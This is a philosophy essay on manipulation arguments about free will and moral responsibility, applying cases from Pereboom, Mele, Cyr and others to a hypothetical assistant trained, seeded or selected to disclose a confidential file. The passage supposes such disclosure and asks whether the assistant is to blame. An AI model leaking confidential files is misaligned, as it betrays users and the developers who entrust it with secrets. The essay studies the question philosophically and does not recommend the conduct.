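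*Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns 2011) makes a similar change to Ernie's story. Diana now lives in an indeterministic universe and plans everything Ernie will ever do. Because of the way she built his zygote, there is a small chance every few seconds that he will be incapacitated. He never is, so he does exactly what she planned. Kearns wanted a story in which manipulation could explain Ernie's lack of freedom without determinism. He thinks it far from obvious that this Ernie is unfree, but grants it for the sake of argument.

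The size of the chance seems to matter little. Thirty years contain about 189 million five-second intervals. If Ernie's chance of collapsing in each interval were one in 19 billion, he would have a 99% chance of reaching thirty as Diana planned. If it were one in a million, his chance of reaching thirty would be less than one in 10⁸⁰. Someone who excuses an Ernie who was likely to survive has no obvious reason to blame one who survived though it was very unlikely, since both did the same things for the same reasons.

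The odds matter so little because the chance of collapsing doesn't give Ernie another action to take. A collapse would happen to him, and the only thing he can do at any moment is what Diana planned. Kearns mentions that this inability to do otherwise might explain Ernie's lack of freedom better than the manipulation does. An incompatibilist can therefore excuse both men and still hold that open alternatives matter. The equivalent for the assistant would be a server that occasionally crashes in the middle of a disclosure, and nobody would think the risk of a crash made the assistant responsible.

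### Victims with more than one option

Many libertarians require real alternatives, not just a chance of collapse. De Marco and Cyr use "parallel cases" for stories in which a manipulated agent meets such requirements.

Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers made an early attempt in 2001. In their example, an eccentric neurologist kidnaps Jenny, a painter, and gives her the psychology of a computer hacker. She wakes unaware of what he did, hears on the news about a Brussels bank's new computer system, and steals a large sum from the bank. Cyr thinks Jenny's innocence is no objection to the more sophisticated libertarian theories, because their conditions for responsibility already exclude agents with this kind of history.

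Matt King's 2013 case is aimed at one such theory, Robert Kane's. Kane holds that responsibility depends on "self-forming actions", undetermined choices that shape a person's character. In his best-known example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees a mugging and is torn between calling for help and hurrying on. Nothing determines which effort will succeed, and Kane thinks she can be responsible either way. In King's case, brainwashers produce the same conflict. Cyr's *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* (2016) quotes the passage, in which Ann is an ambitious businesswoman who also takes other people's needs seriously. Beth is neither very ambitious nor especially helpful until the brainwashers implant both of Ann's motives in her. When Beth sees a mugging, she is torn just as Ann would be.

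Which of two things Beth does is now a matter of chance. King argues that anyone who excuses a brainwashed Beth in a deterministic world should excuse this Beth too. If so, manipulation is a problem for incompatibilists as well as for compatibilists.

Cyr doubts that King's story involves manipulation in the usual sense. The brainwashers gave Beth her options, but she is about as likely to take one as the other, so they have not made her do anything in particular. He also argues that she fails Kane's own test, which requires a modest kind of control over each of the competing efforts. Kane compares this to what John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call guidance control. On their theory, an agent has this control only if she has taken responsibility for the process that produces her action. To do so, she must see that her choices affect the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame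 her for them, and hold these beliefs on suitable evidence. Beth does not know what the brainwashers did, so she has not yet taken responsibility for the processes they installed.

Cyr repairs the case by giving Beth time to form her character. In the new version, Beth is a professor whose dean wants her to be as industrious as Ann. A team implants Ann's dispositions in her and makes sure she goes through the same steps that formed Ann's character. The team will incapacitate Beth if she ever acts differently from how Ann would have, but she never does. In the process, she comes to see herself as fairly open to praise and blame, and she has good evidence for this view even though she knows nothing about the team. One day she passes a mugging and hurries on to her committee work. Cyr concludes that Beth meets Kane's conditions, and that anyone who still excuses her must think those conditions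 insufficient.

Mele published another parallel case in 2019, which De Marco and Cyr retell with small changes. Paru is a very kind woman who dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Manipulators replace her values with a killer's. The next day, the past and the laws of nature leave it open until the last moment whether she will choose to kill Peter, choose to kill Pecker or fall unconscious. She kills Peter. People who excuse Natalie, whom the electromagnetic storm changed, will probably excuse Paru too, although she could have chosen differently. De Marco and Cyr note that some philosophers conclude from such cases that libertarians have lost their advantage over compatibilists, while others conclude that both are wrong and the sceptic is right.

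None of Paru's alternatives allows her to behave decently. King's Beth could have stopped to help, which is partly why it is less clear that anyone manipulated her into hurrying on. Parallel cases seem to involve a trade-off. If the manipulators leave a decent option open at fair odds, they have only weak control over their victim. If they remove that option, libertarians can say that the victim was not free to do right, and can excuse her without changing their theory. Cyr tries to avoid the trade-off by leaving the decent option open and having the manipulators stand ready to stop anyone who takes it.

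### A plan that Diana is ready to enforce

Cyr's 2020 case extends this threat to a whole life. Diana knows the laws of her indeterministic world and a great deal about human genetics. She assembles Ernie's zygote so that he will have exactly the beliefs, desires and values she wants before he makes any morally significant decision. This makes it possible, and more likely than otherwise, that he will live as she planned and perform a particular act at thirty. If he ever departs from the plan, she will obliterate him at once.

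Diana also arranges Ernie's circumstances without his knowledge. She once makes him ill just before a party where he would have met the love of his life, because meeting her would have made the planned act unthinkable. As it happens, Ernie never departs from the plan, and he performs the act at thirty.

In this story, chance plays a part throughout Ernie's life. He repeatedly has to choose between his duty and his own interest, nothing determines which he will choose, and his choices shape his character, as Kane requires. Cyr adds details to satisfy other libertarian theories. Timothy O'Connor holds that the agent himself, rather than any event within him, must cause the intention to act, so Cyr stipulates that Ernie himself causes his. Carl Ginet's theory doesn't require a free decision to have a cause, but it requires a certain feeling of acting, which Ernie's decision also has.

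Cyr argues that Ernie has real alternatives, even though he would not survive taking them. Ernie can choose the other action, and Diana would destroy him only after he chose it. This is Cyr's reply to the objection that Ernie's only alternative is destruction, which would make him no better off than the Ernie who might collapse.

Cyr aims to show that libertarians and compatibilists face the same difficulty. He does not himself judge that this Ernie, or the one in the deterministic story, lacks responsibility. But anyone who excuses the deterministic Ernie needs a principled reason to blame this one, because Diana designed both and secretly used them for her own ends. If there is no such reason, libertarian theories give the wrong verdict here, and manipulation counts equally against every theory on which people are responsible.

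A libertarian could answer that alternatives matter, since only the undetermined Ernie could have done something else. Cyr argues that this makes the original manipulation argument redundant, because its real objection would then be that determinism removes the ability to do otherwise. Compatibilists have long had replies to that objection, and the story about a goddess would add nothing to it. Cyr seems right about the argument, but a libertarian who always found the older objection convincing loses little by agreeing.

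It is also unclear what the threat of destruction contributes. Ernie didn't know about it and never triggered it, so it cannot have influenced what he did. If he is not responsible, that must be because of how Diana built him and arranged his circumstances, unless a threat that is never triggered can also put an agent at someone's mercy.

### Determinism or manipulation as the explanation

In his 2001 book, Pereboom originally argued that the best explanation for why the manipulated Plum is not responsible is that his act results from a deterministic process that began with factors beyond his control (quoted in Matheson 2015, *In defence of the Four-Case Argument*). Pereboom concluded that the ordinary Plum in Case 4 is not responsible either, since the same is true of him.

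Pereboom also considered the rival explanation that Plum is blameless because other people manipulated him. He asked readers to replace the neuroscientists with a machine that had formed spontaneously, without any designer. If it induced the same states in Plum, he would look just as blameless. A compatibilist could reply that people aren't responsible if either agents or machines produced their motives, but Pereboom thought the only reason for such a rule would be to save compatibilism.

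Mele's collapse cases count against Pereboom's explanation, because Plum looks blameless in them without being determined. Pereboom returned to the role of this explanation in a 2007 reply to Mele and in his 2014 book. A defender has a fairly good answer, which is that people can have more than one excuse. An undetermined victim who looks blameless therefore shows only that determinism is not necessary for an excuse, and it could still be sufficient. The Plum who might have collapsed is also in nearly the same position as the original Plum, since factors beyond his control settled everything about what he would do except whether he would stay conscious to do it. If Pereboom's explanation relied only on those factors, and not on strict determinism, it would cover both men and still apply to ordinary people in a deterministic world.

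Paru's case is harder to explain this way, because factors beyond her control did not settle which twin she would choose to kill. The explanation would have to be something like "her values came from factors beyond her control". That would threaten everyone's responsibility, since people in an indeterministic world also start life with values they did not choose. Many sceptics could welcome this result, but Matheson describes Pereboom as holding that libertarian free will is possible, so he cannot accept an explanation that rules it out.

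Matheson thinks that Pereboom never needed to explain why Plum is blameless. If the machine's victim looks blameless too, manipulation by another agent is not essential to the verdict on Plum, and compatibilists lose their reason for not extending that verdict to Case 4. The argument would then refute compatibilism without showing why it is false. On this view, Mele's cases attack a part of the argument that Pereboom could have left out.

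But the machine, unlike an ordinary upbringing, intervenes directly in Plum's brain as he reasons. A compatibilist could say that this intervention excuses him, whether neuroscientists, a machine or a storm causes it, and that ordinary people in a deterministic world have no such excuse.

### The dilemmas of Kearns and King

Kearns asks defenders of the manipulation argument what the manipulation contributes to Ernie's lack of freedom. If it contributes only in combination with determinism, then determinism alone is not enough to make anyone unfree. If manipulation is enough without determinism, the relevant comparison is between the Ernie who might collapse and an ordinary determined person. Kearns sees little reason to think the two are alike. Mele supported the claim that there is no difference by pointing out that Ernie has no say over his zygote, the rest of the universe or the laws,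 which together fix his future. In the indeterministic story, these things do not fix his future.

The remaining possibility is that manipulation contributes nothing. In that case Ernie should look just as unfree when it is missing or goes wrong. Kearns offers four stories, all set in deterministic worlds, to test this:

- Diana miscalculates, and Ernie leads a life quite unlike the one she had planned.
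- Diana could predict Ernie's actions, but she does not do so and has no plan for his life.
- Ernie discovers that Diana created him and fulfils her plan out of gratitude.
- A slight error by Diana lets Ernie find out about the plan, and he rebels and lives differently.

Kearns thinks only a committed incompatibilist would call any of these men unfree. If he is right, much of the impression that the original Ernie is unfree comes from someone secretly manipulating him and succeeding. A compatibilist can therefore reject the argument without deciding whether Ernie is responsible. Kearns also suggests that the rebel could support a positive argument for compatibilism, since he looks free and his actions are determined.

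According to Matheson, Patrick Todd replied in 2013 that manipulation may be needed to make us see that Ernie is not responsible without being part of the reason he is not. Matheson finds this implausible and perhaps incoherent. If manipulation was our only evidence that the victim is blameless, we lose that evidence when we learn that manipulation is irrelevant to his blamelessness.

Todd's distinction makes sense. A dye can make a tumour visible on a scan without causing the tumour. But a doctor who sees the tumour only when she uses the dye needs an independent reason to believe the dye isn't creating the image. Kearns's failed plans are like scans without the dye, and most people who consider them see nothing wrong with Ernie's freedom.

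King's dilemma, set out in Cyr's 2016 paper, concerns the premise that the manipulated agent is not responsible. If a defender of the premise gives a reason specific to manipulation, it will not apply to ordinary people. If she gives a more general reason, it will probably be a sourcehood requirement that nobody in a deterministic world can meet, and compatibilists already reject that requirement. If she gives no reason and relies on intuition, King replies that his torn businesswoman is just as intuitively blameless, so the same kind of argument would refute incompatibilism.

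Neal Tognazzini tries to give a general reason. He thinks that an incompatibilist may fairly use manipulation stories to motivate her demand about sourcehood. On his account, she worries that the victim's acts and values seem to be at someone else's mercy. Cyr quotes his remark that this would be true "even if the manipulator only made the action 99 percent probable", so her worry is not simply that the manipulators guaranteed the act. This explains why a small chance of collapse does so little to make Plum seem responsible. It also makes strict determinism look less central to the argument than the conclusion suggests.

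Cyr thinks that an incompatibilist can safely rely on intuition instead. A sceptic already denies that anyone is responsible, so she can excuse the torn businesswoman and remain an incompatibilist. At most, the businesswoman's case shows that some libertarian theory is mistaken.

The parallel argument also needs the claim that nothing relevant separates a manipulated person from ordinary people in an indeterministic world. Cyr rejects this claim. In a deterministic world, what manipulated people and ordinary people do is determined by factors beyond their control. He finds nothing comparable that they share in an indeterministic world. Manipulators make a specific act likely. Ordinary people also begin with values they did not choose, but these values do not make any specific act likely decades later, because people can reflect on them and change them. Cyr therefore uses parallel cases only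 against particular libertarian theories, by describing manipulated people who meet those theories' conditions.

### Success rates of 99%, 50% and 1%

To apply these cases to the assistant, suppose its developer secretly wants the confidential file to get out and trains the assistant to disclose it. Her success rate is the probability, before training begins, that the assistant will disclose the file when it receives the prompt. Suppose also that the assistant does disclose the file.

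Tognazzini's remark applies directly to the 99% case. An incompatibilist who excuses Ernie has no good reason to blame the assistant just because the plan had a 1% chance of failing. De Marco and Cyr draw a related point from the collapse cases. Deery and Nahmias hold that a manipulation argument needs a manipulator who can predict the victim perfectly, but if the victims in indeterministic cases still seem blameless, the argument doesn't need perfect prediction.

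The developer could also reach 99% without determinism by correcting errors as they arise. In Matheson's version of Case 1, neuroscientists monitor Plum's brain and add only what his own states lack, so that his reasoning stays on course and still causes what he does. Reinforcement learning also works by repeated correction, so it can produce fairly reliable behaviour from random draws.

When the plan has a 50% chance of success, much depends on how it would have failed. In another paper, Todd asks why the Diana of the deterministic story is not worried that Ernie will use his free will in a way she would not like. He takes her lack of nervousness as a sign that Ernie is not free to do otherwise. A developer with a 50% success rate does have reason to be nervous. But if all the failures would be crashes, she is worried about her servers and not about what the assistant will choose, and the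 assistant is in the same position as the Ernie who might collapse. If the failures would be refusals, the assistant is more like King's torn businesswoman, because the developer has given it a motive to disclose but has not ensured that it will act on that motive.

She could add software that shuts the assistant down as soon as it begins to refuse. Cyr holds that an agent remains at the manipulator's mercy if the manipulator would have destroyed the agent for departing from the plan, even when the planned act was far less than 99% probable. The assistant might therefore still be excused if disclosure was only 50% probable. But the shutdown software did nothing in the run in which the assistant disclosed the file, so it is hard to see how it could excuse that disclosure.

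A developer's success rate does not measure her influence on the outcome. Cyr's contrast between manipulated and ordinary people seems to support the view that a developer with a 1% success rate had almost no influence, because the developer's plan did not make the disclosure likely. But if the chance of disclosure would have been one in a million without her training, she made it ten thousand times more likely, and the assistant would almost certainly have kept the file confidential without her. A developer with a 50% success rate might have raised the chance only from 49%. Tognazzini's worry about whose values produced the act therefore seems more serious in the 1% case, provided that the assistant acted on a motive the developer supplied.

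A success rate also leaves out when the chance occurs. A rate of 50% could mean that half of all training runs produce an assistant that discloses the file 98% of the time, and the other half produce one that discloses it 2% of the time. It could also mean that every run produces an assistant that discloses it half the time. In the first case, an assistant that discloses the file was probably almost certain to do so once its training ended, and most of the refusals would have come from assistants that never existed. Plum, Ernie, Beth and Paru all face their chances during their own lives, so their cases give little guidance about a chance that was over before the agent existed.

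Most real developers want confidential files to stay confidential. If a developer trains an assistant to refuse to disclose them and it refuses 99% of the time, each disclosure is a failure of her plan. In that case, the closest human example is Kearns's miscalculation story, in which Ernie looks free partly because he is not living the life Diana chose for him. The failure of the developer's plan counts against calling the assistant her tool when it discloses a file. But Hakli and Mäkelä could still say that values the assistant cannot shed compelled it to disclose the file, whether or not anyone intended that.

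### Why mid-life cases are a poor guide to training

De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed parallel case of original design, Cyr's story of the Ernie whom Diana would destroy. Kearns's Ernie has no real alternatives, so he does not meet the usual libertarian conditions. They think it is hard to write a version in which the agent meets those conditions and still seems blameless. Without such a version, they say, parallel cases may put libertarians and compatibilists on an equal footing only for mid-life manipulation.

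The difficulty is understandable, because readers can compare Paru with the kind woman she was the day before she became a killer, while Ernie has no earlier self. If he also spends thirty years making undetermined choices that gradually form his character, he begins to look like anyone else, apart from his unusual origin.

Cyr's Diana keeps interfering after Ernie's birth, which makes the manipulation more vivid but readers' judgments about the case harder to interpret. A reader who excuses this Ernie may be reacting to the illness before the party rather than to the design of the zygote. The same reader might judge him responsible if Diana had designed the zygote and then left him alone.

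This matters for the assistant because its training resembles original design. Paru's case doesn't show that the assistant would lack responsibility even if it had real alternatives, because Paru lost a character of her own and the assistant had no earlier character to lose. A libertarian can excuse Paru because the manipulators overrode the person she was, and still hold the assistant responsible if it met the libertarian's conditions for responsibility when it disclosed the file. It would also be hasty to conclude that chance makes a designed agent responsible. Many people find the deterministic Ernie blameless, and the difficulty of writing a persuasive indeterministic version does not show that real alternatives would change their minds.

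The mid-life cases are more relevant if a developer retrains an assistant that has a settled character. Even without retraining, a developer may monitor an assistant in use and withdraw it if it misbehaves, much as Cyr's Diana is ready to destroy Ernie. But Diana arranges the events of Ernie's life to bring about one particular act, while most developers do not choose who will write to the assistant or what those people will ask it to do.

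## Chance traits and the selection of random outcomes

Suppose the developer wanted an assistant that keeps files confidential. Her training plan usually produces one, but the seed she happened to use led to an assistant that tends to disclose them. Also suppose that the world is deterministic and the seed came from an ordinary clock. The tendency to disclose is then as fully determined as Ernie's character, but nobody planned it. If Ernie has an excuse only because Diana planned his life, the assistant may have none, even though its training involved no objective chance.

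### Theories that excuse the victims of someone else's plan

Manipulator-focused views hold that a victim isn't responsible because of what another agent did. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, by De Marco and Cyr, compares several of these views and starts from two of Mele's characters. Chuck deliberately made himself wholehearted about his cruelty when he was younger, and now he kills a homeless man. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists implant Chuck's values in her while she sleeps. The next day she kills her neighbour George. Many people blame Chuck and excuse Sally. On a manipulator-focused view, Sally has an excuse because other people used her to bring about the killing. Ernie has the same excuse, although nobody ever changed his values.

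Gideon Yaffe's version comes closest to the question about seeds, because he compares a manipulated person with an unlucky one. Two people grow up shut in a dark room and become equally docile. Someone confined the first to make him docile, while the second was there through misfortune. Yaffe thinks the first is less free, because his captor would have put him back on course if he had begun to turn out differently, whereas nobody would have corrected the second. Nobody was keeping the assistant on course towards disclosure, so it resembles the second person.

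Robyn Repko Waller holds that someone deserves less blame for an act if another agent effectively intends her to perform it and intervenes to bring it about, unless she arranged this herself. The developer had no such intention. Eric Christian Barnes holds that a fully free agent must be able, in some nearby possible situation, to act in a way that nobody in its community has communicated to it. He counts Diana as part of Ernie's community because she directly shapes his development. The developer belongs to the assistant's community for the same reason, but she never meant to give it the idea of disclosing this file.

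Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias ask which earlier factor is the causal source of an act, rather than relying directly on intentions. The source is the factor that best predicts the act when that factor and the background conditions are varied. Suppose Ernie has decided to steal something, but his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so excited that he forgets and walks away. His decision would have been a poor predictor of what he did. Diana, however, would have foreseen the text and built a different zygote. Her decision predicts the act across more conditions than his does, so she is the source. Bernie has no designer like Diana, so the source of his act is his own decision.

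This test also seems to favour blaming the assistant. The developer's decision is a poor predictor of disclosure, because she was aiming for the opposite. The seed is not much better. Chang and colleagues found that repeating a pretraining seed made models only slightly more alike than changing it did, so a small difference in hardware or software might have changed the outcome. The assistant's own decision to disclose is probably the most reliable predictor.

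All this shows at most that the assistant is in Bernie's position, and Pereboom doesn't think Bernie is responsible either. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he discusses the proposal that responsibility requires the absence of intentional manipulation, and notes that Fischer doesn't adopt it. Fischer accepts that an agent can be responsible even if someone intentionally determined its acts, provided that the interference stopped at the start of its life. For both Pereboom and Fischer, it makes no difference whether a developer or a seed gave the assistant its trait. It does matter to people who think that ordinary determined humans are responsible and engineered agents are not.

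### Manipulators who make mistakes

Anyone who relies on the absence of a plan must also account for manipulators whose plans go wrong. De Marco and Cyr change Sally's story so that the psychologists bungle the operation, and she kills her other neighbour, Henry, instead of George. In another version, they go to the wrong address and operate on her instead of their intended subject. In a third, they want their subject to bake a pie for a neighbour, but a mistake turns her into a murderer. Nobody intended any of these killings, yet Sally looks as blameless as before.

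The pie story, in which a manipulator tries to make somebody bake a pie and accidentally makes them commit murder, is close to the AI assistant's case. Both the manipulator and the developer wanted good conduct and accidentally produced bad conduct. A manipulator-focused theorist could loosen her view so that a victim has more of an excuse the better the act fits the manipulator's intention. But this wouldn't excuse the victim in the pie story, because murder doesn't fit the intention to have somebody bake a pie.

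Luck causes a different problem for Deery and Nahmias's theory. A novice surgeon tries to turn a sweet-natured woman, Nelida, into a killer, and succeeds by luck. Most of his later patients die on the operating table, and one survivor becomes obsessed with petting penguins. Since the surgeon had little control over the result, his decision predicts Nelida's killing less well than her own decision does, so on their theory she is the source of the killing. But De Marco and Cyr expect people who excuse Sally to excuse Nelida too.

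Experiments offer the manipulator-focused theorist a little support. De Marco and Cyr report that studies by Phillips and Shaw found a small difference in how much people blamed a manipulated agent, depending on whether the agent did what the manipulator intended or something accidental. Murray and Lombrozo compared a businessman whom someone had drugged to make him desperate to kill with one who became violent when a nut fell into his coffee. De Marco and Cyr object that the drugged man also changed much more, which could explain why people judged the two differently.

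### Storms, machines and bypassed capacities

Unlike the assistant, every Sally lost a kind character overnight, and that loss is central to bypassing views. On these views, Sally isn't responsible because the psychologists changed her values without engaging her capacities to assess, endorse and revise them. Natalie, whose values changed in an electromagnetic storm, has the same excuse. So does Claudia, another of De Marco and Cyr's characters. She is asleep on a bus when a passing truck, carrying a machine that rewrites people's values, hits a rumble strip. A coffee cup falls on the machine's button while it happens to be pointing at her, and when she gets home she kills her neighbour.

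Bypassing cannot be enough for an excuse, however, because it happens all the time. Mele imagines Carl, who has resolved to eat no snacks for six months. About once a day someone flashes a subliminal message that makes him want one, and he gives in about 5% of the time. He could resist, and it is hard to believe that he is responsible when his own body causes the craving but not when the message does. Mele's condition is therefore more demanding. As De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, presents it, an agent isn't directly responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

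1. For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do anything of that kind.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. A very recent process bypassed her capacities, without her consent or responsibility, and changed her values so radically that the act became attractive.
4. Because of the change, either she cannot bring herself to do anything else, or only her new values enable her to.

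Sally and Natalie meet all four conditions, but Carl does not. The assistant with the unlucky seed fails the first because it never had values that ruled out disclosure, so Mele's condition doesn't excuse it, just as it doesn't excuse Ernie. But if a developer fine-tuned a settled, discreet assistant to write better code, and an unlucky seed made it careless with secrets, the assistant would be in much the same position as Natalie.

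Xiaofei Liu thinks that cases without a manipulator favour manipulator-focused views. In Liu's version of Pereboom's machine case, Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals sent out at random by a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals help shape his character and prompt particular thoughts, but he reasons like anybody else. Under their influence, he kills White. Liu argues that this Plum is no different from an ordinary person whose actions are determined, and should count as responsible.

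Bypassing theorists therefore face a dilemma. If they excuse Plum because the signals bypassed his capacities, Liu thinks they must excuse everyone in a deterministic world. If they hold him responsible, they must also hold him responsible when a manipulator sends the same signals, which is the hard line they wanted to avoid.

De Marco replies that Plum's responsibility depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly replace a peaceful man's values with a killer's, Plum has Natalie's excuse. Ordinary people who are causally determined don't have this excuse, because they use their capacities to form many of their attitudes and rarely undergo such reversals. If the signals merely prompt Plum, as a friend's provoking remark might, he is responsible, and it is not hard to accept the same conclusion when a manipulator does no more than that. Changes between these extremes could reduce his responsibility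 without removing it.

Many weak signals over a lifetime are harder to judge. De Marco compares them to advertising and other everyday influences, and emphasises that Plum would still have made a long series of choices he controlled. De Marco admits he doesn't know what people would think if a manipulator had sent every signal.

Training also consists of many small pushes, each affected by the random order of the data. But Plum could evaluate what the signals prompted him to want, whereas the assistant's starting weights, and probably many of the early updates, came before it had any capacities to bypass. De Marco adds that people can become responsible for values they acquired through bypassing, once they have had the opportunity to shed them, learn to resist them or integrate them with their other values. An assistant whose weights stay fixed and which remembers nothing between conversations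 might never have that opportunity. This is a better reason to excuse it than the random seed, and it would apply equally to a trait the developer had chosen.

### Seeds and the luck of being who one is

People don't choose their genes or their early upbringing, and some start life more patient or more cruel than others. Philosophers call this constitutive luck. A trait that results from a random seed seems to be a very pure example, since no one chose it and the agent had it before doing anything. If constitutive luck doesn't excuse people, it is unclear why it should excuse the assistant.

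In *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck*, Cyr argues for the stronger conclusion that people can be responsible for some acts even when their whole character is still a matter of luck. One example is a child's first responsible act, since she has had no earlier responsible acts through which to shape her character. Cyr sees no relevant difference between her and someone who acts from a character that manipulators have just given him. He therefore rejects historicism, the view that an agent's responsibility can depend on how it came to have its character.

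If Cyr is right, the seed is irrelevant to whether the assistant is responsible, because an assistant deliberately engineered to have the same character would be just as responsible. Cyr accepts the corresponding verdict about people, and thinks compatibilists should hold that the agent in the manipulation argument is responsible.

In *Moral responsibility and manipulation* (2020), Mele rejects Cyr's argument. Mele's four-part condition suggests a difference between the child and Sally, because the child's lucky character didn't replace an earlier one that she was responsible for. That seems a good answer for Sally, but it doesn't help Ernie or the assistant, whose positions are closer to the child's. Cyr had earlier given a different answer to the problem of constitutive luck in *Moral Responsibility, Luck, and Compatibilism*, and he took that answer as a reason to prefer compatibilist theories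 that consider an agent's history.

Adults can work on the characters they started with. Someone with a violent temper may learn to control it, and may then deserve some credit for the result. Cyr, in *The Inescapability of Moral Luck*, finds this answer plausible but points out that luck also affects whether the effort succeeds. For example, only some people happen to meet a good teacher. The same problem would apply to an assistant that could revise its own dispositions, since it would start with whatever judgment its seed had produced.

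The luck of a seed might also threaten responsibility even without a manipulator. Ishtiyaque Haji argued that luck poses the same challenge to compatibilism as manipulation does, so existing replies would answer both. Levy disagrees in *Luck and Manipulation Cases*. He distinguishes two luck problems and holds that only one of them appears in manipulation cases and that the existing replies don't solve the other. Showing that nobody engineered the assistant's trait may therefore leave a luck problem unsolved.

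A human conception normally happens once, and the parents raise whichever child results. A developer who dislikes what one seed produced can try another.

### Keeping the run that turned out as planned

Suppose a second developer wants the file to get out. She doesn't know how to train an assistant to disclose it, but about one in twenty seeds produces an assistant that nearly always does. She trains many assistants, gives each one the prompt, and releases one that discloses the file. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

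P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.05 and n = 60, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.95. Fourteen attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success, and ninety would give 99%, though each attempt still has only a 5% chance.

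The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which can easily be false. If all sixty runs continue from the same pretrained weights, those weights may largely determine the result. In the extreme case, one in twenty sets of pretrained weights leads every later run to disclose and the others never do, so sixty runs from the same set give no better chance of disclosure than one. Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during a single run, are usually even less independent, since each develops from the one before.

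Selection also means the developer doesn't need to predict anything. In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue that determinism doesn't imply the possibility of perfect prediction in any world with laws like ours. Even if nobody can work out what a seed will do without running the training, this developer can run it and observe the result.

To test whether selecting a zygote makes someone a manipulator, suppose that Diana cannot build one. Instead, she examines sixty that arose naturally and lets only one develop, because it will grow into a man who brings about the event she wants. Her choice explains why the world contains someone who will do this, but not why he has his character, which would have been the same if she had picked his zygote blindly. He has one of Herdova's marks of a tool, since he would not have existed without Diana's intervention. Another mark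 is that a tool would have done something else if the manipulator had wanted it to. He lacks this one, because if Diana had wanted something else, she would have picked someone else.

On Waller's account, selection probably reduces the agent's blame, since Diana intends the act and intervenes to bring it about. The same applies to the second developer's assistant. The reduction would not apply if the developer selected for something else. If she keeps the run with the best coding score, and coding skill has no connection with disclosure, the released assistant still has a one-in-twenty chance of being a discloser, but nobody planned its disclosure. She might also notice the tendency and release the assistant anyway because it codes so well. She would then have foreseen the disclosure without intending it, which could make her very much to blame, but on Waller's account the assistant would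 still have no excuse. De Marco and Cyr note that manipulator-focused views need not treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide between manipulator and victim.

Selection faces a further difficulty when the first attempt succeeds. De Marco and Cyr tell a second story about Claudia, in which Mac, the driver of the truck, is on his way to her house to use the machine on her. The accident with the coffee cup has the effect he intended, so when he gets a notification on his phone, he just waits. On Deery and Nahmias's theory, Mac's intention now looks like the source of the killing, as it doesn't in the original story, because he would have manipulated her later if the accident had not happened. De Marco and Cyr find it strange that Mac's intention should change whether Claudia is responsible.

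The same applies to two developers who get identical assistants from identical first runs. One would have released whatever came out, and the other would have kept going until she got an assistant that disclosed. Her willingness to continue had no effect on the assistant, and it is hard to see how it could excuse the disclosure. Rejected runs do matter, because users would have met a different assistant if the developer had not rejected them, but they tell us more about the developer's part in the outcome than about the assistant's.

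### Smith and the eggs

Cyr summarises a case of selection among one person's choices from Roger Clarke's *How to Manipulate an Incompatibilistically Free Agent* (2012). Brown, a mad scientist, wants Smith to buy eggs from caged hens instead of the organic ones, which cost a little more. Smith's choice is undetermined and meets the libertarian's conditions for freedom. If she picks the organic eggs, Brown erases her memory of choosing and has her choose again, and he repeats this until she picks the eggs from caged hens.

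Clarke thinks that Smith isn't responsible for this choice, because Brown manipulated her into it. He holds that the manipulation was indirect and left her libertarian freedom intact. If so, libertarians cannot explain why she isn't responsible by saying she wasn't free. Clarke argues that their only promising response would undermine what he considers their best reply to Frankfurt's cases, in which a neuroscientist stands ready to force someone's choice but never has to, because the person makes it unprompted.

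Cyr denies that Brown manipulates Smith. Brown removes some of her beliefs about what she has just done, but he doesn't change her values or desires, and he can't guide her choices. Cyr also disputes Clarke's claim that Smith is "bound to choose the bad eggs eventually", since the organic eggs remain a real option every time. He thinks any problem the case raises for libertarians concerns luck.

Each of them is partly right about the word "bound". Because Brown erases Smith's memory, she cannot learn from her earlier choices or grow tired of making them, so her chance of picking the worse eggs may well stay the same in every round. If it is 5%, she has about a 95% chance of picking them at least once within sixty rounds, and that chance approaches certainty with unlimited time. But her chance in the sixtieth round is still 5%, so Brown has made her very likely to pick the worse eggs eventually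 without making her more likely to do so in any given round.

Cyr's point about values is harder to answer. If Smith chooses the worse eggs in the first round, Brown has only watched, and it would be odd to excuse Smith. If she chooses them in the fortieth, her reasons are the same as they would have been in the first. Cyr adds that she is also responsible for her earlier good choices, and that remembering them may make us less inclined to blame her. Someone who saw only the last round would get a misleading impression of Smith, who picked the organic eggs thirty-nine times out of forty.

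### Selecting weights and selecting outputs

A developer can do to an assistant what Brown does to Smith. She gives it the same prompt sixty times, each time in a fresh conversation, and sends out only an answer that contains the file. If the assistant discloses the file in 5% of its answers, she will probably get one. She hasn't changed the assistant's weights, so on Cyr's account she hasn't manipulated it. A record that contained only the selected answer would make an assistant that usually withholds the file look like one that regularly discloses it.

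The assistant differs from Smith if it knows that software will choose among its answers, because it might then regard each answer as a draft. Writing a draft that contains a secret is not the same as disclosing it, and whoever set up the software decided to send it. If the assistant believes that every answer goes straight to the user, it has as much reason as Smith to regard each answer as its own act.

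A developer who selects among sets of weights is choosing among different assistants. The fifty-nine she rejects are not earlier choices by the assistant she releases, so they cannot count in its favour the way Smith's organic eggs count in Smith's. The released assistant discloses files because of a lasting disposition, and it will do so for users the developer has never met, without any further selection. The developer therefore has more influence on the world than if she had selected a single answer, but the case for attributing the disclosure to the assistant's own character is also stronger. Checkpoints are harder to classify, because they could be stages of one assistant or several closely related assistants.

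Reinforcement learning combines the two kinds of selection, because the developer scores sampled answers and uses the scores to change the weights. The equivalent in Smith's case would be for Brown to adjust Smith's brain after each round so that she cared a little less about hens. Cyr's objection would no longer apply, because Brown would be changing Smith's values. A random draw may still have produced the assistant's first disclosure, but if the developer rewarded it, the developer's preference explains why later disclosures became more likely.

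## The luck objection applied to sampled outputs

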